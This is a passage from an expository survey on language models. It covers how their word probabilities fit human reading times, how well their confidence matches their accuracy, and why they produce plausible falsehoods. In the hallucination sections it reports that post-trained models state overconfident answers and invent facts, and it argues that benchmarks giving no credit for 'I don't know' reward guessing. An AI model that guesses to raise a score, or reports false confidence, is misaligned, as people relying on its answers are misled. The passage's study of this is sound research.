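Larger models matched readers better on the novel, and the same move away from word counts weakened the match far less than it did on the news.

Zhu and colleagues had only one novel, so they couldn't separate genre from everything else about that dataset. Their results therefore don't show that news and encyclopedias cause trouble because they contain more names and facts. The English evidence also counts against a simple genre explanation, because larger models fitted English readers worse even on an Agatha Christie novel.

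### Why GPT-2 beats a crowd

If models know too much, probabilities from people should predict reading times better than probabilities from models. Nair and Oh tested this by comparing GPT-2 small's probabilities with those from cloze answers. They used isolated sentences from amateur novels published online, the Provo passages, and 216 sets of three sentences in which the same word is more or less predictable. For example, "glasses" is easy to predict after "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear" and hard to predict after "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". On average across the sets, about 91% of people supplied the word where it was most predictable and about 1% where it was least predictable.

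The six measures were self-paced reading times for the isolated sentences and the sets of three, and eye-tracking measures (first-pass and go-past durations) for the Provo passages and the isolated sentences. GPT-2's surprisal predicted all four eye-tracking measures better than cloze surprisal did. Neither predicted the two self-paced measures very well, and the difference between them was not significant.

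Nair and Oh then removed possible advantages from GPT-2, one at a time:

- **Fine-grained probabilities.** They drew only as many words from GPT-2 as people had given answers and calculated probabilities from the counts.
- **Distinctions between similar words.** They sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into groups of related tokens, 80 in the main analysis, and gave each token the total probability of its group. If "couch" and "sofa" were in the same group, they became equally likely.
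- **Distinctions between rare words.** They gave the same small probability to every token that occurs less than ten times per million words.

Each change made GPT-2's fit to reading times significantly worse. With the first, GPT-2 no longer predicted reading times better than cloze surprisal did.

The formula for cloze surprisal estimates a word's probability by adding one to its count and dividing by the number of answers plus 200, so that a word nobody gave doesn't have infinite surprisal. With 40 answers, a word that everyone gave has a probability of 41/240 (2.5 bits of surprisal), and a word that nobody gave has a probability of 1/240 (7.9 bits). All the words that nobody gave have the same surprisal, however odd they are, whereas GPT-2 can assign 9 bits to one and 20 to another.

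The result for rare words is consistent with the finding that larger models predict such words too well, because GPT-2 small is at the lower end of the size range. Some ability to tell rare words apart evidently helps a model match readers, but the much greater ability of larger models makes the match worse.

That GPT-2 surprisal predicts reading times better than cloze surprisal therefore doesn't show that the model's expectations are closer to readers' expectations than people's own cloze answers are. Cloze surprisal might predict reading times better if it were estimated from many more answers. Nair and Oh add that the cloze task is untimed and requires people to produce a word, and they suggest timed versions that would leave less room for conscious reflection.

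### Larger models fit cloze answers better but reading times worse

Larger models match reading times worse, but Jacobs and Grobol found that they match cloze answers better. They argue that the capacity to memorise more helps a model find words that suit the meaning of a sentence, but makes it less sensitive to the low-level word statistics that affect how fast people recognise words. If so, both tasks could measure human prediction, but at different stages.

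Timing supports this, since people filling in a blank can think about the whole sentence, while a reader's eyes move on after a fraction of a second. Michaelov and Levy also point out that better language models predict some other measures of language processing better, including the N400. So a worse fit to reading times doesn't mean larger models are less human-like in every respect.

The choice of words probably also matters. Jacobs and Grobol scored the models on words that people had supplied, in sentences that experimenters had written. Reading-time studies use all the words in a text except a few that researchers filter out, so they include names that hardly any reader could have supplied. A larger model can get better at ranking "hive" and "swarm", which improves its match with cloze answers, while also learning that the astronomer is Carrington, which worsens its match with readers.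 Comparing cloze answers and reading times for the same words, across model sizes, would show how much of the conflict the choice of words explains.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

For a reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born, the uncertainty before "Tupelo" is epistemic, because looking up the fact would remove most of it. A model that has learned the fact has less of this uncertainty. The text has the same entropy for everyone, as it did for Cover and King's bettors, so when a model's average surprisal is lower than a person's would be, its advantage comes from something that can be learned or remembered.

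A model may predict a word that people cannot by using a writer's preference for one adjective over another, or a word from three pages earlier, rather than a fact about the world. A long reading time at a name also doesn't prove that the reader failed to expect it. Oh and Schuler cite evidence that names take longer to process than common nouns because they call up more associations. Almost everyone can predict "Presley" after "Elvis", so a delay there may have little to do with missing knowledge. This is another reason to ask readers what they knew.

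A low surprisal at "Tupelo" also does not show that the model registers in any way that it knows the answer. The regressions use only the probability the model gave to the word that appeared, and that probability can be the same for a half-forgotten name as for one of many suitable verbs. The proposed questionnaire could distinguish these cases for a human reader, but reading-time studies have no equivalent for the model.

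## Do a model's probabilities match how often it is right?

Researchers check a model's probabilities in large groups because a single one, such as the probability it gives "Tupelo", can't be checked on its own. They use questions with one right answer.

### Bins, diagrams and calibration error

The usual test is multiple choice. The prompt contains a question and four options labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The researcher takes the model's logits for the four letters and applies softmax to get probabilities that add up to 1. The most probable letter is treated as the model's answer, and its probability as the model's confidence.

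Hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins. Here are invented results for 200 questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50% | 40 | 42% | 45% | 3 points |
| 50–70% | 40 | 61% | 55% | 6 points |
| 70–90% | 50 | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| 90–100% | 70 | 97% | 90% | 7 points |

A reliability diagram shows each bin as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares confidence with accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. Answers with a similar probability from its predecessor,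 GPT-3.5, were right only 55% of the time.

The expected calibration error (ECE), which Ilia and Aziz used for next-word predictions, combines these gaps into one number:

ECE = Σ (questions in bin ÷ all questions) × |share right − average confidence|

In the example, the ECE is (40 × 3 + 40 × 6 + 50 × 8 + 70 × 7) / 200 = 6.25 points, or 0.0625. The formula doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts the overall share right from the average confidence. Here that gives 74.6% − 69.5%, or about 5 points of overconfidence. This is less than the ECE because the model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin.

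Chance alone produces some calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model would rarely get exactly 42% of 40 questions right, and in a test of this size its ECE would average about 0.04. Researchers also choose their bins differently, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

A low ECE doesn't require any knowledge either. When *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model only to reduce its ECE, its ECE fell almost to zero and its accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. AUC and the Brier score are useful alongside ECE. AUC measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right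 and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. It depends on both ranking and calibration. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

### Lettered options and "none of the above"

The founding study on language models is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They tested four pretrained models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and several other sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects.

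The largest model was well calibrated on most of these questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, however, accuracy and calibration error had no noticeable correlation, so the model could be well calibrated on a subject it often got wrong.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was better with lettered options, where each answer is a single token, than with BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and has the model write out its choice. Kadavath and colleagues would expect no calibration at all if the prompt left out the options, because the probability of a right answer would be split between "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and other wordings.

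Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples didn't help. The trouble probably has more to do with the option itself than with having to judge each answer on its own merits instead of comparing it with others. When the prompt showed the same model one answer and asked whether it was true or false, the model was well calibrated, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

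### Judging an answer, and predicting one

Kadavath and colleagues then had the models judge their own answers. A model first answers an open question, such as who was the third president of the United States. The researchers then show it the question and its answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. They call the probability the model assigns to (A) P(True).

The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and predicting the missing words in LAMBADA. With a fixed prompt containing six hand-written examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated, and nearly all arithmetic answers got a P(True) above 50%. With 20 solved examples from the same test, it was reasonably well calibrated. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own answers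 to the same question before asking about one of them also helped, at least when answers were short.

Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones, perhaps because larger models' mistakes are more plausible. Some of the good calibration is trivial, because small models got nearly every mathematics problem wrong and could be calibrated by giving every answer a probability near zero.

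In the last set of experiments, the model had to predict the probability that it would answer a question correctly before proposing any answer. The researchers called this probability P(IK), for "I know", and added an output to the network for it. To get training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the best prediction was 67%. Unlike in the probe experiments on correctness, they adjusted the whole network during this training, so the results show what a model can learn to predict rather than what it already represented.

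The largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. To see whether these predictions transfer to other subjects, the researchers compared a version trained on trivia alone with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and programming. Neither version was trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Test | AUC, trivia only | AUC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
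|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The model's ranking transferred to new tasks better than its calibration did. After training on trivia alone, it was better at separating problems it could solve from those it couldn't in arithmetic than in trivia, but its Brier score was worse in arithmetic because its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score was much worse than the score from always predicting 50%.

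P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than what the particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size that had learned from different text. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46%, compared with 41% on the 826 that only model B answered correctly. B's averages on the same two sets were 41% and 48%. Each model's P(IK) therefore partly reflected its own knowledge, but the averages differed by only 5 to 7 points between the two sets.

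P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model to estimate P(IK) only on questions without such articles.

### What post-training changes

The best-known illustration of how post-training affects calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which shows two reliability diagrams for multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's points lie close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model's are much further away. Yet the two models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tested. So post-training can worsen a model's confidence estimates without making its answers less accurate.

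Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem in a model trained with human feedback, and largely fixed it by raising the temperature, the number the logits are divided by before softmax. With a temperature of 2.5, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% become about 68%, 11%, 11% and 11%, and the order of the options stays the same. The same temperature worked on three different tests, so in this case post-training seems mainly to have exaggerated the differences between the model's probabilities.

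More recent models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU before and after post-training. The post-trained versions received the questions in chat format, with markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
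|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated after post-training. Gemma 3 4B's calibration error (ECE) of 0.42 is about the same as its share of wrong answers, as we would expect if it gave its top answer a probability close to 100% almost every time. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests the test had only five questions per subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of a few hundredths, so the small differences between the pretrained models are probably due to chance. Most of the increases in ECE after post-training are too large for chance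 to explain.

Post-training itself accounts for most of the rise in calibration error. It raised the average ECE by 0.13 even without the chat format, and the format added another 0.03. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the format's effect to a bias towards the model's own answers. They showed post-trained models the same answers, either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely each was to be correct. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared as the assistant's reply, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting an answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to get a better estimate.

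Researchers disagree about which part of post-training makes a model's probabilities match its accuracy less well. One explanation is that the models that score replies during training with human feedback tend to give confident replies higher scores, whether right or wrong. But training a model to imitate sample dialogues seems to have this effect on its own. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that training models to follow instructions made them overconfident on MMLU, whichever set of instructions the developers had used. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce answers at random with given probabilities, much like tossing a coin. In one run, the total variation distance from the target was 0.16 to 0.22 for three pretrained models and 0.33 to 0.54 for their post-trained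 versions. The developers of one of the three, Mistral, describe its post-training as imitation without human feedback. In a further test on OLMo-2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training.

Adjusting the temperature doesn't always fully restore the calibration lost in post-training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, a model trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies had an ECE of 0.20. Adjusting the temperature reduced it to 0.11, and further training designed to restore calibration reduced it to 0.02. *SupportCal* (2026) instead chooses a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities close to those of its pretrained version. This needs no answer key, but it works only to the extent that the pretrained version is well calibrated.

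### Calibration over meanings

In free text, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but a model gives each wording its own probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead measure a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning, using another language model to help with most questions. If the largest group contains 35 of the 50 answers, the model's confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if the answer in the largest group is right for 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

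Pretraining only trains a model to predict tokens, but this should also make its confidence match its accuracy. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its top group on many questions, but the group is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording in the top group, and raising all the others to compensate, would reduce the model's log loss. Pretraining minimises log loss, so it should already have made such an easy improvement.

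The argument can be made exact. Write c for the confidence and a for the share of these questions on which the top group is right. Multiply the probability of every wording in that group by eᵗ, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The average loss, in nats, changes by

ln(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − a·t

At t = 0 the change is zero and its slope is c − a. If c is greater than a, a small negative t reduces the loss. If c equals a, the curve has its minimum at t = 0, so no such adjustment helps. In the example, the best adjustment reduces the loss by 0.033 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment that depends only on its confidence would reduce its loss.

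The rest of their explanation is a conjecture, though they prove weaker versions of some steps. They assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. To change the probability of all answers that mean Paris, the model has to change probabilities from the first token on, before the wording is determined. So it must have some information at the start about how likely it is to end up with each meaning, but that information doesn't have to include which answer is correct.

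This implies that pretrained models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but that post-training with rewards or preferences can break calibration, as can writing out the reasoning first. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Larger models were no better calibrated than small ones, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

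When pretrained models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common final answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the 50 samples gave that answer. This fits the explanation that a model can't predict an answer from the question alone when it has to work the answer out.

The researchers also tested this condition directly. They trained small additions to five pretrained models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. Where the prediction was accurate, the original model was well calibrated. Most of the cases with both inaccurate predictions and poor calibration involved written reasoning, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly. The smallest model is stronger evidence of a link between predictability and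 calibration, because when it answered in a sentence, without written reasoning, its answers were still hard to predict and its calibration was poor.

The theory may also explain why researchers disagree about imitation training. Because this training uses log loss, it can preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral trained only this way was better calibrated than one trained further on preferences. But the theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text. Sample dialogues are much less varied than pretraining text, so a model may lose calibration on quiz questions the dialogues don't cover.

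Semantic calibration concerns only the top group, so it doesn't guarantee that the model divides the remaining probability correctly. Similarly, GPT-2 could have a low calibration error on the author's words while its full distribution differed greatly from people's. Semantic calibration also doesn't make popular misconceptions less likely. If most of the training text repeats an error, a model that predicts the text well will be confident in the error.

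### People and models on the same questions

People are often overconfident too. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people with five post-trained models on yes-or-no questions that require reasoning from several facts. An algorithm generated the questions, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each person answered 10 questions from a set of 2,000 and said how likely each answer was to be correct.

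People got 66% right and gave an average confidence of 70%. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, so poor performance alone doesn't explain why the models were more overconfident.

People who said they were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 when they gave 100%. For every 10-point drop in confidence below that, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points, while GPT-4o's and o1's fell by about 25. When people said they were 50% sure, they were right 54% of the time.

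Sun and colleagues conclude that models are worse at judging the limits of their knowledge when they are less certain. A simpler reading is that the models used only a narrow range near the top of the confidence scale, so a drop from 90% to 80% went with a large drop in accuracy. Such confidence scores are badly calibrated but still help separate right answers from wrong ones.

The study also found a correlation of only 0.08 between people's average confidence in a question and the models'. Noisy ratings would weaken the correlation, but it also suggests that people and models lacked different knowledge. If low confidence came mainly from unclear questions, both would tend to be less confident on the same ones.

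Overconfidence depends on the task. Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to predict the results of American football games. People were slightly underconfident, ChatGPT was well calibrated and Google's Bard was marginally overconfident. None of them was much more confident in the predictions that turned out right than in the others. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a wider set of tasks, in which both people and chatbots tended to overestimate beforehand how well they would do. Only people adjusted their estimates when asked afterwards how they had done. According to Trent Cash, people who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically guess 16 afterwards.

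Michael and colleagues tested 11 post-trained models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It may be largely statistical, because confidence that responds only weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

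One of the six sets, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and current age and asks for their age at death and the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability, so researchers can check each stated confidence without waiting for an outcome. Models that write out their reasoning before answering stated an average confidence of 53.5%, when the true average probability was 54.2%. The other models stated an average of 66.5%, when the true average was 52.8%. Post-training therefore doesn't always lead to poor stated confidence.

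We can learn little about pretrained models from these comparisons, because they all use post-trained models and stated confidence rather than the probabilities the models assign to answers. Stated confidence can differ greatly from those probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked pretrained models for a percentage, the ECE was between 0.17 and 0.52, far worse than for the probabilities of the letters in multiple choice. Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), a model gave lower confidence in the role of a layman than in the role of an expert, regardless of its accuracy. A better comparison would give people and pretrained models the same multiple-choice questions and take the models' confidence from the probabilities of the letters.

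### What the average leaves out

Calibration describes groups of answers, so even a perfectly calibrated model can give the wrong probability for some kinds of question. Suppose a model gives 70% to its answers on 50 geography questions and 50 history questions, and gets 90% of the geography questions and 50% of the history questions right. It is calibrated over the whole set, but 70% is too low for geography and too high for history. Sorting the questions by subject would expose this error, but other errors could still cancel out within each subject.

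Even if a model were calibrated within every subject, that wouldn't show whether a particular probability was low because the model lacked knowledge or because the outcome was hard to predict even with more knowledge. In LifeEval, the models' guesses had on average a 9.6% chance of being within a year of the true age at death. A calibrated model would state about 10%, and no amount of study would raise that much, because people of the same age and sex die at very different ages. The 18% for the rodeo question was low because the model lacked a fact, which one Wikipedia article supplied. A model can answer either kind of question wrong and still be calibrated.

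How widely a model's answers vary can be a poor guide to whether it will get a problem right. On programming problems, Kadavath and colleagues found that the entropy of the answers became less useful for predicting success as models grew, because larger models often wrote several different programs that worked. They had expected varied answers to be a sign that a model didn't know the solution.

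## Why a calibrated model still guesses

A model that has never seen a person's birthday can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365. These probabilities are calibrated, since one in 365 such dates is right. But a chatbot writes by sampling from its probabilities, so it gives the wrong date 364 times out of 365.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces them and that they survive post-training because the usual tests of models reward guessing.

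### Facts that appear once in training

The first half of the argument builds on an earlier theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) about how often a model would state falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts that no rule can settle, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability also occur in ordinary text with that probability, on average. This kind of calibration depends on how often people write something, whereas the calibration of quiz answers depends on how often the answers are right.

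Imagine a training text with 100 statements about birthdays. Twenty people come up once each, and another twenty come up four times each. If we take out one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the person it mentions appears nowhere else in the text. So about 20% of new statements from the same source should be about people the text doesn't mention. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

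A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can't tell the true dates from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of this 20% goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

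Here n is the number of training documents, and the share of facts seen once is their number divided by n. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the averages that calibration requires. A model that only repeated facts from its training text would never state a falsehood, but it would give unseen facts a probability of zero when they make up 20% of new text. Its miscalibration would then be at least 0.2, so the bound would allow an error rate of zero.

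The formula uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many other facts are missing from the training data. The model may remember every fact it saw once, and its errors are about the missing ones. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that repeats training facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. Its share of false statements is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound cannot be made much stronger in general.

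The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the documents are independent samples from a source that never changes, that each states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. There must be far more possible falsehoods than facts, and all unseen statements must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in text. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but differ in expected frequency, n multiplies the third term, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound then becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough.

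This version of the theorem fits birthdays badly. Each true date has only 364 false alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which more than cancels a 20% share of facts seen once. The theorem works better for facts about what someone ate for lunch, where the possible falsehoods are almost endless.

The theorem also doesn't explain why models invent references, since most books and articles appear several times in a large training text. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models lack the capacity to store them all. The theorem doesn't predict errors in arithmetic either, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn.

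### Generating and judging

The 2025 paper adds prompts and the answer "I don't know", and derives the bound from a simpler task, which is to judge whether a statement is valid. The test set for this task is half valid statements, sampled from the training distribution, and half errors, picked at random from all possible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. For a single prompt with V valid answers,

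error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the total frequency of those statements in text.

In the proof, twice the misclassification rate equals the share of errors labelled valid plus the share of valid text labelled as errors. Each error labelled valid has a probability above 1/E, so the first share is less than the model's probability of generating one of these errors. The second share is, to within δ, the model's probability of generating something it labels an error. Some of that output may be valid, but each valid statement labelled as an error has a probability of at most 1/E, so these statements account for at most V/E, and the rest of that output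 is errors.

For the unknown birthday, V is 1 and E is 364, if we leave out "I don't know" for now. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is below 1/364, so it labels all of them errors. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half of the test set, so the misclassification rate is one half. It labels nothing valid, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

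For many people's birthdays at once, Kalai and colleagues derive a new version of the bound on facts seen once:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the bound again holds with at least 99% probability. The paper summarizes the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong. That is right only for very large N. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. The error rate weights each question by how often it comes up, so Einstein's birthday counts more than a stranger's.

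The link to judging also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. An old type of model predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of", so it can choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" at most half the time, however much text it was trained on. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and found one.

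### Can a model abstain and stay calibrated?

A model could instead say "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a system that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator, otherwise says "I don't know", and never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

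But such a system isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense. Suppose that people answer 90% of birthday questions in the training text and say "I don't know" to the other 10%. A calibrated model copies this proportion, so it abstains on about 10% of the birthdays it has never seen and makes up a date for the rest. A model that abstains on every unknown birthday does so 100% of the time, compared with 10% in the text, so δ for these questions is 0.9. Adding more "I don't know" to the text helps only partly, because people wrote it based on what they knew, not on what the model would know.

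The same model can be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, for example if it answers only when it is 95% confident and is right 95% of the time. So a model can abstain and still have accurate confidence in its answers, but it can't also match how often people abstain. The title of the 2023 paper therefore suggests a stronger result than its theorem proves.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write that aligned models should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated. This too is true only of calibration to text. GPT-4's loss of calibration in post-training, which both earlier papers cite as an illustration, is a poor example. The multiple-choice questions used to measure its calibration had no "I don't know" option, and being overconfident in a wrong letter doesn't prevent a false answer.

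The bound holds for any model, but only pretraining gives a reason to expect a small δ. If δ weren't zero, a simple adjustment would reduce the log loss, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' argument about confidence. Post-training can reduce errors by letting δ grow. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

A developer could also leave the pretrained model unchanged and add a rule that withholds any low-probability answer. But the rule would also block good continuations of open-ended sentences like "Vänern is", so the system would need another signal, perhaps from the hidden states, to determine when to abstain.

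### Tests that reward guessing

DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, and its instructions allowed it not to answer, so pretraining alone can't explain its invented birthdays. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to evaluate models, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a birthday guess then has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the zero for abstaining. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale but may still score "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

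A penalty for errors changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0, an answer with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

p > L/(1 + L)

Suppose a model is 95% sure of each of its answers to 60 questions and 20% sure of each of its answers to 40 others, and is calibrated on both. It gets 65 right and 35 wrong if it answers everything, but 57 right and 3 wrong if it abstains on the 40 it is less sure of.

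| Penalty per error | Answering pays above | Score if it answers everything | Score if it abstains on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −40 | 48 |
| 9 | 90% | −250 | 30 |

(The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question include the penalty for a wrong answer, because the penalty determines when a model should abstain. In their 2026 article, they tested this with four post-trained models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They compared ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the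 safeguard scored better than ordinary answers for all four models at every penalty. When the stated penalty was zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

This shows that which version of a model looks better depends on the scoring. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from tests, because the researchers didn't train any models under different scoring. Post-training that favours confident replies could also produce guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, since a guess still loses no points when the search finds no answer.

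### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, gave much the same reason for building a test that penalises errors, AA-Omniscience. It asks factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and answering pays above 50%. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

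wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes right answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of its answers were wrong.

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The October figures imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

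| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

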